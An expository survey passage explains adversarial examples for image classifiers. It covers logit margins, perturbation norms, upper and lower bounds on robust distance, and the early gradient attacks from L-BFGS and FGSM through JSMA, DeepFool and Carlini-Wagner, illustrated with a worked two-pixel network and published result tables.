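# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: attacks that shift the logits, and the turn to formal verification

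## Logits, confidence and the size of a change to an image

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though it still seems ordinary to a person. The most studied targets are image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. After a slight, carefully chosen change, a person sees the same cat or handwritten 7, but the classifier returns another label, often with high confidence. According to the taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently discovered in 2013 how to compute such changes by following gradients. Researchers have since published many defences, and stronger attacks have broken many of them. This is a large part of why some researchers now try to prove, for a given network and image, that no small change can alter the label.

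### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, its intensity from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour picture has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a dataset used in much of this research, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each takes 3,072 numbers. Altering a picture means adding a second list of numbers to the first. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this second list the perturbation in their survey of the field, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

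A neural network turns the pixel values into scores, one per label, through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and usually applies a fixed non-linear function to each result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without a non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The final scores are called logits, written Z, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest logit.

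A network with two pixels and two labels is small enough to work through by hand. Let x1 and x2 be the pixel values, each between 0 and 1, let A and B be the labels, and let

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Z_A = h1
- Z_B = h2 + 0.4

For the image (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 1.0 and h2 is 0.2, so the logits are 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, and the network classifies the image as A. A label's logit margin is its logit minus the largest logit among the other labels, so A's margin is 0.4. When the predicted label's margin falls to zero, the image is on the decision boundary, the set of images where two labels tie for the largest logit.

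The ReLU in h2 splits the square of possible images along its diagonal. Where x1 is larger than x2, h2 equals x1 − x2. On the other side, h2 is 0 and Z_B is constant at 0.4. The logits are linear functions of the pixels within each half. ReLU networks of practical size are also piecewise linear, but they have far too many pieces to list.

Attackers use the gradient of the logits with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which each logit changes as each pixel changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead. At (0.6, 0.4), the gradient of Z_A is (1, 1), because brightening either pixel raises the sum x1 + x2, and the gradient of Z_B is (1, −1). The gradient of A's margin is the difference between them, (0, 2). A small change to x1 therefore leaves the margin unchanged, because it changes both logits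 equally, while lowering x2 by 0.01 reduces the margin by 0.02.

### What confidence measures

Logits can be any real numbers, and most applications want something that looks like a probability. The softmax function supplies it by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

softmax(Z)_A = exp(Z_A) / (exp(Z_A) + exp(Z_B))

with one term in the denominator for each label. The results are positive and sum to 1. The softmax value of the winning label is the network's confidence. In the small network exp(1.0) is about 2.72 and exp(0.6) about 1.82, so the confidence in A is 2.72 / 4.54, or about 60%.

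Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator, so confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Let the margin M be the highest logit minus the second-highest. With two labels, the confidence is exactly 1 / (1 + exp(−M)). With more labels, it also depends on the remaining logits. If the numerator and denominator are divided by the top label's exponential, the label with the second-highest logit contributes exp(−M) to the denominator, and each remaining label contributes between 0 and exp(−M). For m labels, the confidence therefore lies between 1 / (1 + (m − 1)·exp(−M)) and 1 / (1 + exp(−M)). With a thousand labels, a margin of 0.4 is compatible with confidences from about 0.15% to nearly 60%.

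Multiplying the weights and the constant of the small network's last layer by 20 multiplies both logits by 20. At (0.6, 0.4) the logits become 20 and 12, the margin becomes 8, and the confidence in A rises from 60% to 99.97%. The decision boundary does not move, since 20·Z_A equals 20·Z_B at exactly the images where Z_A equals Z_B. Both versions give the same label to every image in the square, so any change to an image that alters its label in one version also alters it in the other. The robust distance, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the label of a given image, is therefore the same in both.

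Rescaling of this sort is routine, usually in the other direction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were more confident than their accuracy warranted. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Dividing all its logits by one well-chosen number reduced the gap to 1.3 points. This made confidence a better guide to accuracy on ordinary images, but it changed no predicted labels, so every adversarial example still fooled the network.

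The robust distance depends on both the margin and how fast the margin can fall as the image changes, so neither high confidence nor a large margin is evidence that the distance is large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) traced the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 photograph and found that it dropped from 10.2 to 0 within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. By the formula above, a margin of 10.2 among ten labels means a confidence of at least 99.96%. For comparison, they took a network whose design limits how fast its logits can change. Its margin fell slowly, and they could guarantee its label out to a distance of about 0.24.

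### Measuring the change

"Slightly altered" needs a number, and the literature mostly uses three. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who attack networks by optimising the difference between logits, build a separate attack for each of them:

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. In a colour picture a pixel counts once, whether one of its three values has changed or all of them.
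- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square the change to every value, add up the squares and take the root.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many others change as well.

The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite orders. Turning one black pixel of an MNIST digit white gives a value of 1 in all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 norm of 784, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L∞ norm of 0.1, so it is the larger change by L0 and L2 but the smaller by L∞.

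None of the three norms matches human perception of similarity. If a detailed photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, a viewer will notice nothing, although all three norms of the change may be large. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and they leave the search for a better measure to others. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, also call the choice of measure a difficult question, and they use the same family of norms for consistency with earlier work. A norm gives attackers and defenders a common rule that a computer can check, but a result about small norms covers only part of what people mean by a picture that looks the same.

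The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. A value of ε is incomplete without its norm. On an MNIST digit, ε = 0.1 in L∞ permits changes with an L2 norm as large as 2.8, which is 28 times the limit set by ε = 0.1 in L2.

Papers also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, which means raising that label's logit above all the others. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so some other logit only has to exceed the correct label's. The two tasks are the same when there are only two labels. If there are ten, an attacker can run a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong labels and keep the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate version of this procedure.

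Computing the gradient directly requires the network's weights. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, and may only be able to submit images and see the outputs. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is strong, and few real attackers would know that much. Researchers make it anyway because they want to test how a network holds up in the worst case, and because a defence that works only while its details stay secret is weak.

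### Bounds from above and below

For most networks of practical size, nobody can compute the robust distance of an image exactly. In their introduction, Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to bound it. The first is to construct an attack. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because if it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3, the nearest one is no farther away than that. If attacks are weak and often fail, however, the upper bound may not be useful. The second is to prove a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. They judged this approach sound but much harder in practice, and noted that all attempts up to then had needed approximations.

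A failed attack gives no bound of either kind. To see why, suppose an attacker of the small network may change each pixel of the image (0.6, 0.4) by up to 0.3.

| Image (x1, x2) | L∞ change | Z_A | Z_B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | B |
| (0.6, 0.19) | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.81 | B |

Darkening x1 by the full budget of 0.3 leaves A ahead of B, 0.7 to 0.4, but darkening x2 by the same amount makes B the winner. The first attack's failure therefore doesn't show that the network withstands changes of 0.3, and the second attack's success shows that the robust distance is 0.3 or less. A smaller change that stops at x2 = 0.19 also succeeds, which lowers the upper bound to 0.21. The bound fell because the attack improved, not because the network became more fragile.

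Proving a lower bound requires an argument that covers every possible change. Suppose neither pixel changes by more than ε. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each change by at most 2ε, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. So Z_A falls by at most 2ε, Z_B rises by at most 2ε, and A's margin of 0.4 shrinks by at most 4ε. For any ε below 0.1, the margin stays positive and the label stays A under any attack, including those not yet invented.

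The robust distance in L∞ therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.21. At least some of this gap arises because the proof allows for a fall of 2ε in Z_A and a rise of 2ε in Z_B at once, which no single image can produce. Z_A falls by the full 2ε only if both pixels darken, and Z_B rises by the full 2ε only if x1 brightens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the general version. They divide the winning label's margin over each rival by the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink, and the smallest quotient is a lower bound on the robust distance. They observe that any successful attack gives an upper bound, while a lower bound is not easy to find. The rate is hard to compute for a large network, and a cautious overestimate of it makes the guaranteed distance small. Scaling up the logits inflates confidence but leaves the guaranteed distance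 unchanged, because the margin and the rate grow by the same factor. With the logits multiplied by 20, the small network has a margin of 8 that can shrink by 80ε, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.1. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show this cancellation for networks in general. For very small networks, the exact robust distance can be found, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2017 with a program that searches for the nearest adversarial example and proves that none is nearer.

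The corresponding figure for a whole test set is robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under attack within the budget. Attacks can again overestimate this figure because they may miss adversarial examples, while proofs can underestimate it because they may fail to cover safe images. Chiron and colleagues state formally that the true robust accuracy lies between the share that proofs certify and the share that survives attack. If 600 of 1,000 test images survive the best known attack and proofs cover 450 of them, the true figure is between 45% and 60%.

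A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label a network gives an image. Brau and colleagues point out that this label may still be wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", a valid certificate guarantees only that it will give the same label to every altered version within the budget. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if it has a certificate and the network labels it correctly.

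## 2013–2016: the first gradient attacks

Earlier work on deep networks had implicitly assumed that if a network labels an image correctly, it will also give the correct label a high probability for all images within some small distance of it, because a tiny change to a picture doesn't normally change what it shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by using optimisation to search for exceptions. They found one very close to every image they tried, on every network they studied.

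### The L-BFGS attack

Given an image x and a wrong label t, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the change r with the smallest L2 norm for which the network labels x + r as t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The trouble is that "has label t" is either true or false, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. They replaced it with the loss that training uses for label t:

J_t = −log softmax(Z)_t

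This loss is near 0 when the network is confident in t, and it grows without limit as t's softmax value approaches 0. The attack then minimises

c · |r| + J_t(x + r)

over all changes that keep the pixels in range. L-BFGS, the optimisation routine that gave the attack its name, uses a short memory of past gradients to estimate how a function curves.

The constant c sets how heavily the optimisation penalises distance from the original image. If c is very high, the optimisation leaves the image unchanged and the attack fails. If c is very low, it reaches label t but may move far from the original. The closest adversarial image therefore comes at the highest c that still succeeds, which the attacker finds by rerunning the optimisation with different values. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead of the distance.)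 The method would give the exact robust distance if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate local minima. Network losses aren't convex, so the attack gives only an upper bound.

The bounds were still small. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. On AlexNet, a network trained on the thousand-class ImageNet photographs, distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They published a row of these altered pictures, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". On MNIST, the averages ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the classifier. Random noise was far less effective, as a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly with noise of size 1, which made them hardly readable.

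The more accurate classifiers in these tests were not harder to fool. A network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.64% and an average distortion of 0.058, while a plain linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% had almost the same distortion, 0.062. The hardest classifier to fool, with an average distortion of 0.14, was a linear one whose weights the researchers had deliberately kept so small that it misclassified a fifth of the test digits.

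The same paper also tried to find a lower bound on the size of adversarial perturbations. For each layer of AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed a limit on how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The product of these limits bounds how fast the outputs can change. They noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one would not show whether they exist. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. With a bound that large, even a logit margin of 10 would guarantee the label only within an L2 distance of about 0.00001.

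### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on one network often fooled another, a property now known as transfer. This suggests that the examples do not depend entirely on accidents of one network's training, such as its random starting weights.

Their most demanding test split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half, then altered test digits to fool one of the first two networks. The altered digits fooled the other network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time and the third network 5.9% of the time. Random noise of similar size caused error rates of 2.4% and 2.6%, so the 5.9% rate was only modestly higher than the rate for noise. When they enlarged each change by about 60%, to a distortion of 0.1, while keeping its direction,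 the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%.

A minimal adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary of the network used to make it, so a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still label it correctly. The direction of the change transferred between networks much better than the exact image did. This transfer matters more for security than the size of the distortion, because an attacker who can't see a network's weights can train a substitute and use it to develop the attack.

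Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that these might be extremely improbable "pockets" scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A random test image would then almost never be adversarial but would always have an adversarial example nearby. It is hard to see why two separately trained networks would have the same pockets.

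### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long optimisation with a single step. Let J be the loss for the correct label, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small change η, the loss rises by approximately

g1·η1 + g2·η2 + … + gn·ηn

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε, which is an L∞ budget. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, by adding ε where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The estimated rise in the loss is then ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and no other change within the budget does better on this estimate. This is the fast gradient sign method:

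x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

It needs one backward pass through the network, the computation that training already performs for every image.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two images look the same to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this ε to match the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels.

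The two-pixel network has only two labels, so the loss for A rises exactly when A's margin falls, and the attacker can work with the margin directly. The margin's gradient at (0.6, 0.4) is (0, 2), so the sign step leaves x1 alone and lowers x2 by ε. With ε = 0.25, the image becomes (0.6, 0.15), the logits become 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B, and A's margin is −0.1. B wins with a confidence of about 52%. In the version of the network with all logits multiplied by 20, the same image gives logits of 15 and 17, and the rescaling alone raises B's confidence to 88%.

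Lowering x2 by 0.21 would have been enough, as the earlier table showed, but the sign step always uses the whole perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner note that it was designed for speed, not to find the smallest change. The sign step maximises an estimate of the loss at a fixed distance, whereas the L-BFGS attack tries to minimise the distance.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation for why such a crude step works. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, a sign step shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because every pixel's change pushes the score in the same direction. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Adding 10.5 to one logit multiplies its exponential in the softmax by about 36,000.

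If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.007 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The two changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms, and a person would see faint noise in either case. For n pixel values, the aligned change produces a shift √n times as large, or about 388 times as large here.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close to being weighted sums, because designers favour nearly linear parts that are easy to train, such as ReLU and the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. This reversed the earlier speculation, which had blamed extreme non-linearity.

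They offered several kinds of evidence. The sign step worked on very different models, including a linear one:

| Classifier | ε | Error on altered test images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A perturbation with an ε of 0.25 is plainly visible on a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images beforehand, so the ε for that dataset isn't comparable with one on the 0-to-1 scale.

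They also followed one digit along its sign direction and plotted all ten logits. The curves consisted of straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This fits the idea that adversarial examples occupy broad regions better than the idea that they sit in tiny pockets, and broad regions would also help explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier, a change aligned with one network's weights will be roughly aligned with another's. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, which combines its members' outputs, still had an error rate of 87.9% on examples aimed at a single member.

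They tested the idea further by giving examples made on a maxout network to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only near particular stored patterns. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, the two models chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and radial basis networks, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier agreed with the maxout network more often, as predicted, but 54.3% is still well above chance with ten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the radial basis network also has a strong linear component, and they concede that their hypothesis doesn't account for every shared mistake.

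The attack's success supports the argument less than it first seems to. A gradient step works only if the loss rises along its path, but the rise doesn't have to be linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked the network's linear pieces directly and found that images and their sign-step versions lie on different pieces, with more bends along the sign direction than along a random one. This refutes the literal claim that the network is one linear function between the two images. A looser version could still hold, in which a logit climbs fairly steadily across many pieces. Carlini and Wagner observed roughly this with their own adversarial examples, as the target's logit rose almost linearly on the way to them. Later explanations give more weight to the training data and to high-dimensional geometry.

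### Many small steps, and a test on paper

If the loss surface bends, a large single step can overshoot the place where the gradient was a good guide. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small sign steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each:

x_next = clip(x_now + α · sign(∇J(x_now)))

After each step, the iterative sign method clips the image so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε and all values stay within the valid range. In the original experiments, pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, the step size α was 1, and the number of steps was about 1.25ε or ε + 4, whichever was smaller. Like the single-step method, the iterative method raises the loss within a fixed L∞ budget, so an attacker who wants the nearest adversarial example has to repeat it with different values of ε. The closely related projected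 gradient descent later became the basis of the most durable kind of adversarial training.

Many of ImageNet's thousand labels are similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that lowers the loss for the label with the lowest predicted probability, which might make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane.

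They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the classifier Inception v3. The single-step method cut accuracy by about half even at ε = 2, but raising ε to 32 reduced it little further. The iterative methods made finer changes and fooled the network more often at moderate values of ε, though the untargeted version lost this advantage at around ε = 48.

All these attacks hand the network exact pixel values. A camera doesn't allow that, so Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor light, and cropped the pictures out automatically. They made no attempt to adapt the attacks to printing. For randomly chosen images at ε = 16, the share that Inception labelled correctly was as follows:

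| Method | Clean, photographed | Altered, digital file | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Iterative sign method | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Printing causes some errors by itself, so the fair comparison is between photographs of clean images and photographs of adversarial ones. The single-step attack worked almost as well on paper as on digital files. The least-likely-label attack, by far the strongest on digital files, lost most of its effect when printed. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative methods like this one find subtle patterns of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

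A second experiment fits that explanation. It used only images whose altered version had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence before printing. This selection should have favoured the attacker, and it did for the single-step method, where accuracy on the altered photographs fell to 5.1%. But for the iterative sign method, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. Each setting used only 102 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the single-step and iterative methods is much larger.

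Some printed pictures also fooled a phone app that ran a different network, though the demonstration had no measured success rate. The photographs were also taken nearly head-on. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that Kurakin and colleagues didn't test rotation or zoom, and didn't produce physical examples aimed at a chosen label. Whether an attack survives printing may also depend on the equipment. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated this kind of test with budgets from 2 to 16 out of 255, ordinary digital attacks failed after printing. Attacks that accounted for printing when computing the change succeeded, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero.

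### Changing only a few pixels

A sign step alters nearly every pixel slightly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to alter as few pixels as possible, however much each one changed, which means keeping the L0 norm of the change small. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each pixel, and uses it to build a saliency map that scores the pixels.

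To reach a target label t by brightening pixels, JSMA searches for pixels that raise the output for t and lower the sum of the other outputs. It scores each such pixel by multiplying the sizes of the two rates of change. The attack sets the highest-scoring pixels to full intensity, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the network classifies the image as t or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

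Very few single pixels both raise the target output and lower the others, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs. In their example, one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the other outputs at 0.1. A second pixel lowers the others at 6 but also lowers the target at 0.5. Together they meet both conditions, raising the target at 4.5 and lowering the others at 5.9. JSMA computes these rates from the logits, the layer before the softmax, because the softmax produces extreme derivatives. The L-BFGS and sign attacks instead use gradients of a loss computed from softmax values.

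Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 targeted examples from MNIST digits. The classifier assigned the chosen label to 97.10% of them, and the successful examples had 4.02% of their pixels changed on average, or about 32 out of 784. The changes are visible as bright speckles, but people can usually still read the digits. Online participants correctly read 95% of unaltered digits, 90% of digits with up to about 14% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more changes than that.

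The attack is greedy: it picks the best pair at each step and never undoes a change, so it may alter more pixels than necessary. It can also get stuck. On the two-pixel network, brightening x1 raises both logits equally and brightening x2 lowers B's, so neither pixel qualifies for target B, and neither does the pair. A version that darkens pixels succeeds on this network by setting x2 to 0, which gives B the higher logit, 1.0 to 0.6, but changes x2 by nearly twice as much as necessary. On MNIST, darkening succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

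Carlini and Wagner identified two more weaknesses in JSMA. It gives all the other labels equal weight, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the logit of some very unlikely label by 15. Its search over pairs of pixels also takes too much computation on large images. They estimated about 2^36 operations per step for a 299 by 299 colour image, and found that the success rate falls sharply without pairs. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet at all.

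### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) returned to the original aim of finding the smallest L2 change, but accepted any wrong label. For a linear classifier, this change can be computed exactly. The boundary between the current label and each rival is flat, and its distance from the image is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of that difference's gradient. The attacker computes this distance for every rival and moves the image straight to the nearest boundary.

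DeepFool handles a neural network's curved boundaries by treating the network as linear around the current image, moving the image to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeating until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On the two-pixel network, the margin is 0.4 and its gradient has length 2, so the boundary is 0.2 away. The first move reaches (0.6, 0.2), where the labels tie. The extra 2% lowers x2 to 0.196, where B has the higher score, 0.804 to 0.796.

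DeepFool's quotient resembles the one in Weng and colleagues' lower bound, except that it uses the margin's rate of change at the current point instead of the fastest rate nearby. The rate at a single point is much easier to compute, but the resulting quotient is not a guaranteed lower bound.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On an MNIST network, its average change was 0.20 of the image's L2 norm, against 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for the sign method. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, L-BFGS more than 4 seconds, and the sign method 20 milliseconds. The comparison of sizes disadvantages the sign method, which is designed for the L∞ norm and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapted DeepFool to L∞, the gap on the same network narrowed, with averages of 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the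 sign method.

DeepFool can't aim at a chosen label, and its inventors acknowledge that it is greedy and may miss the smallest change. They also showed how much a poor estimate of that change can mislead. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples from the sign method, then measured its robustness with both attacks. The sign method exaggerated the benefit of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

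## 2016: optimising the difference between logits

Carlini and Wagner wanted attacks that would give tighter upper bounds on the robust distance and serve as a benchmark for defences. They kept the L-BFGS attack's approach of minimising a distance plus a loss, but tested alternatives for almost every part of it. Their main change was to replace the cross-entropy loss, −log softmax(Z)_t, with the largest non-target logit minus the target's logit.

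### From a constraint to a penalty

For an image x and a target label t, the attacker wants the change δ that solves this problem:

minimise D(x, x + δ)
such that the network labels x + δ as t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

D is the distance in one of the three norms. As in the L-BFGS attack, a function with a slope has to stand in for the condition on the label. Carlini and Wagner use a function f that is zero or negative when the network gives the label t, and positive otherwise. They add f to the distance:

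minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)
such that every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Here the constant c multiplies the loss, so a higher c gives more weight to reaching the target class. In the L-BFGS formula, c multiplied the distance, so a higher c had the opposite effect. The L2 version of the attack uses the squared distance.

The two-pixel network from the first section shows what c does. At (0.6, 0.4), lowering x2 by d reduces A's margin from 0.4 to 0.4 − 2d. If f is A's margin while A leads and 0 afterwards, the attack on target B minimises

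d² + c · max(0.4 − 2d, 0)

As d grows, the first term rises at a rate of 2d and the second falls at a rate of 2c, so the two rates are equal at d = c. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at x2 = 0.3, where A still leads by 0.2, so the attack fails. With c = 0.2, the minimum reaches the boundary at d = 0.2, and it stays there for any larger c because f cannot fall any further.

The attacker doesn't know in advance that 0.2 is enough, so the attack looks for the smallest successful c by binary search. Suppose 0.1 fails and 1 succeeds. The search tries the midpoint, 0.55, which succeeds. It then tries 0.325 and about 0.21, which also succeed, and about 0.16, which fails, and continues towards 0.2. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library that includes the attack, describes the same search. The library also keeps the closest successful image found during each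 minimisation.

On the small network, any c above 0.2 would work equally well. Real networks have curved boundaries, and a very large c gives worse results on them. The first steps follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance, so the search can end at an image farther from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful c was usually a good choice. In one test, it gave a distance within 5% of the best for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%.

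No single c suits every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best c the attack found for each image on MNIST, and the values ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of about 65,000. This is partly because the best c depends on the scale of the logits. If the small network's logits are all multiplied by 20, the attack succeeds from c = 0.01 upwards, although the boundary hasn't moved.

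### Seven candidate objectives

Many functions could serve as f, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven. They gave each 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value of c. The first version of their paper, from 2016, reports untargeted attacks on 1,000 random instances. In the table, "correct" means the correct label, and the attack tries to lower the quantity described.

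| Objective | What it measures | Mean L2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Logarithm of the correct softmax value (cross-entropy with its sign reversed) | 2.03 | 100% |
| f2 | Correct softmax value minus the largest other one, with a floor at 0 | 1.34 | 78% |
| f3 | A smoothed f2 | 1.33 | 53% |
| f4 | Amount by which the correct softmax value exceeds one half, with a floor at 0 | 1.58 | 73% |
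| f5 | Minus the logarithm of the wrong labels' combined softmax value | 1.11 | 100% |
| f6 | Correct logit minus the largest other logit, with a floor at 0 | 1.11 | 100% |
| f7 | A smoothed f6 | 1.13 | 100% |

Some of the objectives also include a constant so that they equal zero at the right point. The mean distances for f2, f3 and f4 exclude the images on which the attack failed, because a failed attack has no distance.

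The revised version of March 2017 repeats the comparison for targeted attacks, using objectives that centre on the target class's scores. Its printed formulas for f1 and f5 appear to contain sign errors, which is one reason to describe the objectives in words. With randomly chosen targets, the mean L2 distance was 3.47 for the logit difference f6 and 4.35 for cross-entropy, and the softmax difference f2 succeeded only 44% of the time. The distances are not comparable between the two versions, or with those of the finished attack below, but in both versions the logit difference clearly beat cross-entropy, the loss that earlier papers had suggested most often.

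### Why one value of c suits a logit difference

A fixed c works well only if the loss stays about equally steep throughout the search. The objectives behave very differently on the version of the small network with logits 20 times larger, which starts with a margin of 8 and a confidence of 99.97%. The table shows how much each objective falls when A's margin falls by one unit.

| A's margin | f1, cross-entropy | f2, softmax difference | f5, wrong labels' logarithm | f6, logit difference |
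|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original image) | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Just above 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −4 (B leads by 4) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The logit difference has a slope of 1 up to the boundary and 0 beyond it. Cross-entropy is nearly flat at the original image because the softmax value of A is so close to 1 that a small drop in the margin hardly changes it. Cross-entropy then becomes about 3,000 times steeper and is steepest after the attack has succeeded.

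For this network, no value of c makes the cross-entropy search stop at the boundary. When c is below about 1.4, the pull towards B is too weak to overcome the distance term, and gradient descent stalls before x2 has fallen by 0.03. When c is above that, the loss outweighs the distance term and x2 falls all the way to 0, a change of 0.4, which is twice what the attack needs. With the logit difference, any c from 0.01 upwards puts the minimum at the required change of 0.2.

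Carlini and Wagner blame the same overshoot for cross-entropy's poor result. They say the loss has no lower limit, so gradient descent can keep lowering it by moving farther from the original image, and it ends up with "very strong, but very distant" adversarial examples. Rony and colleagues add that the loss grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

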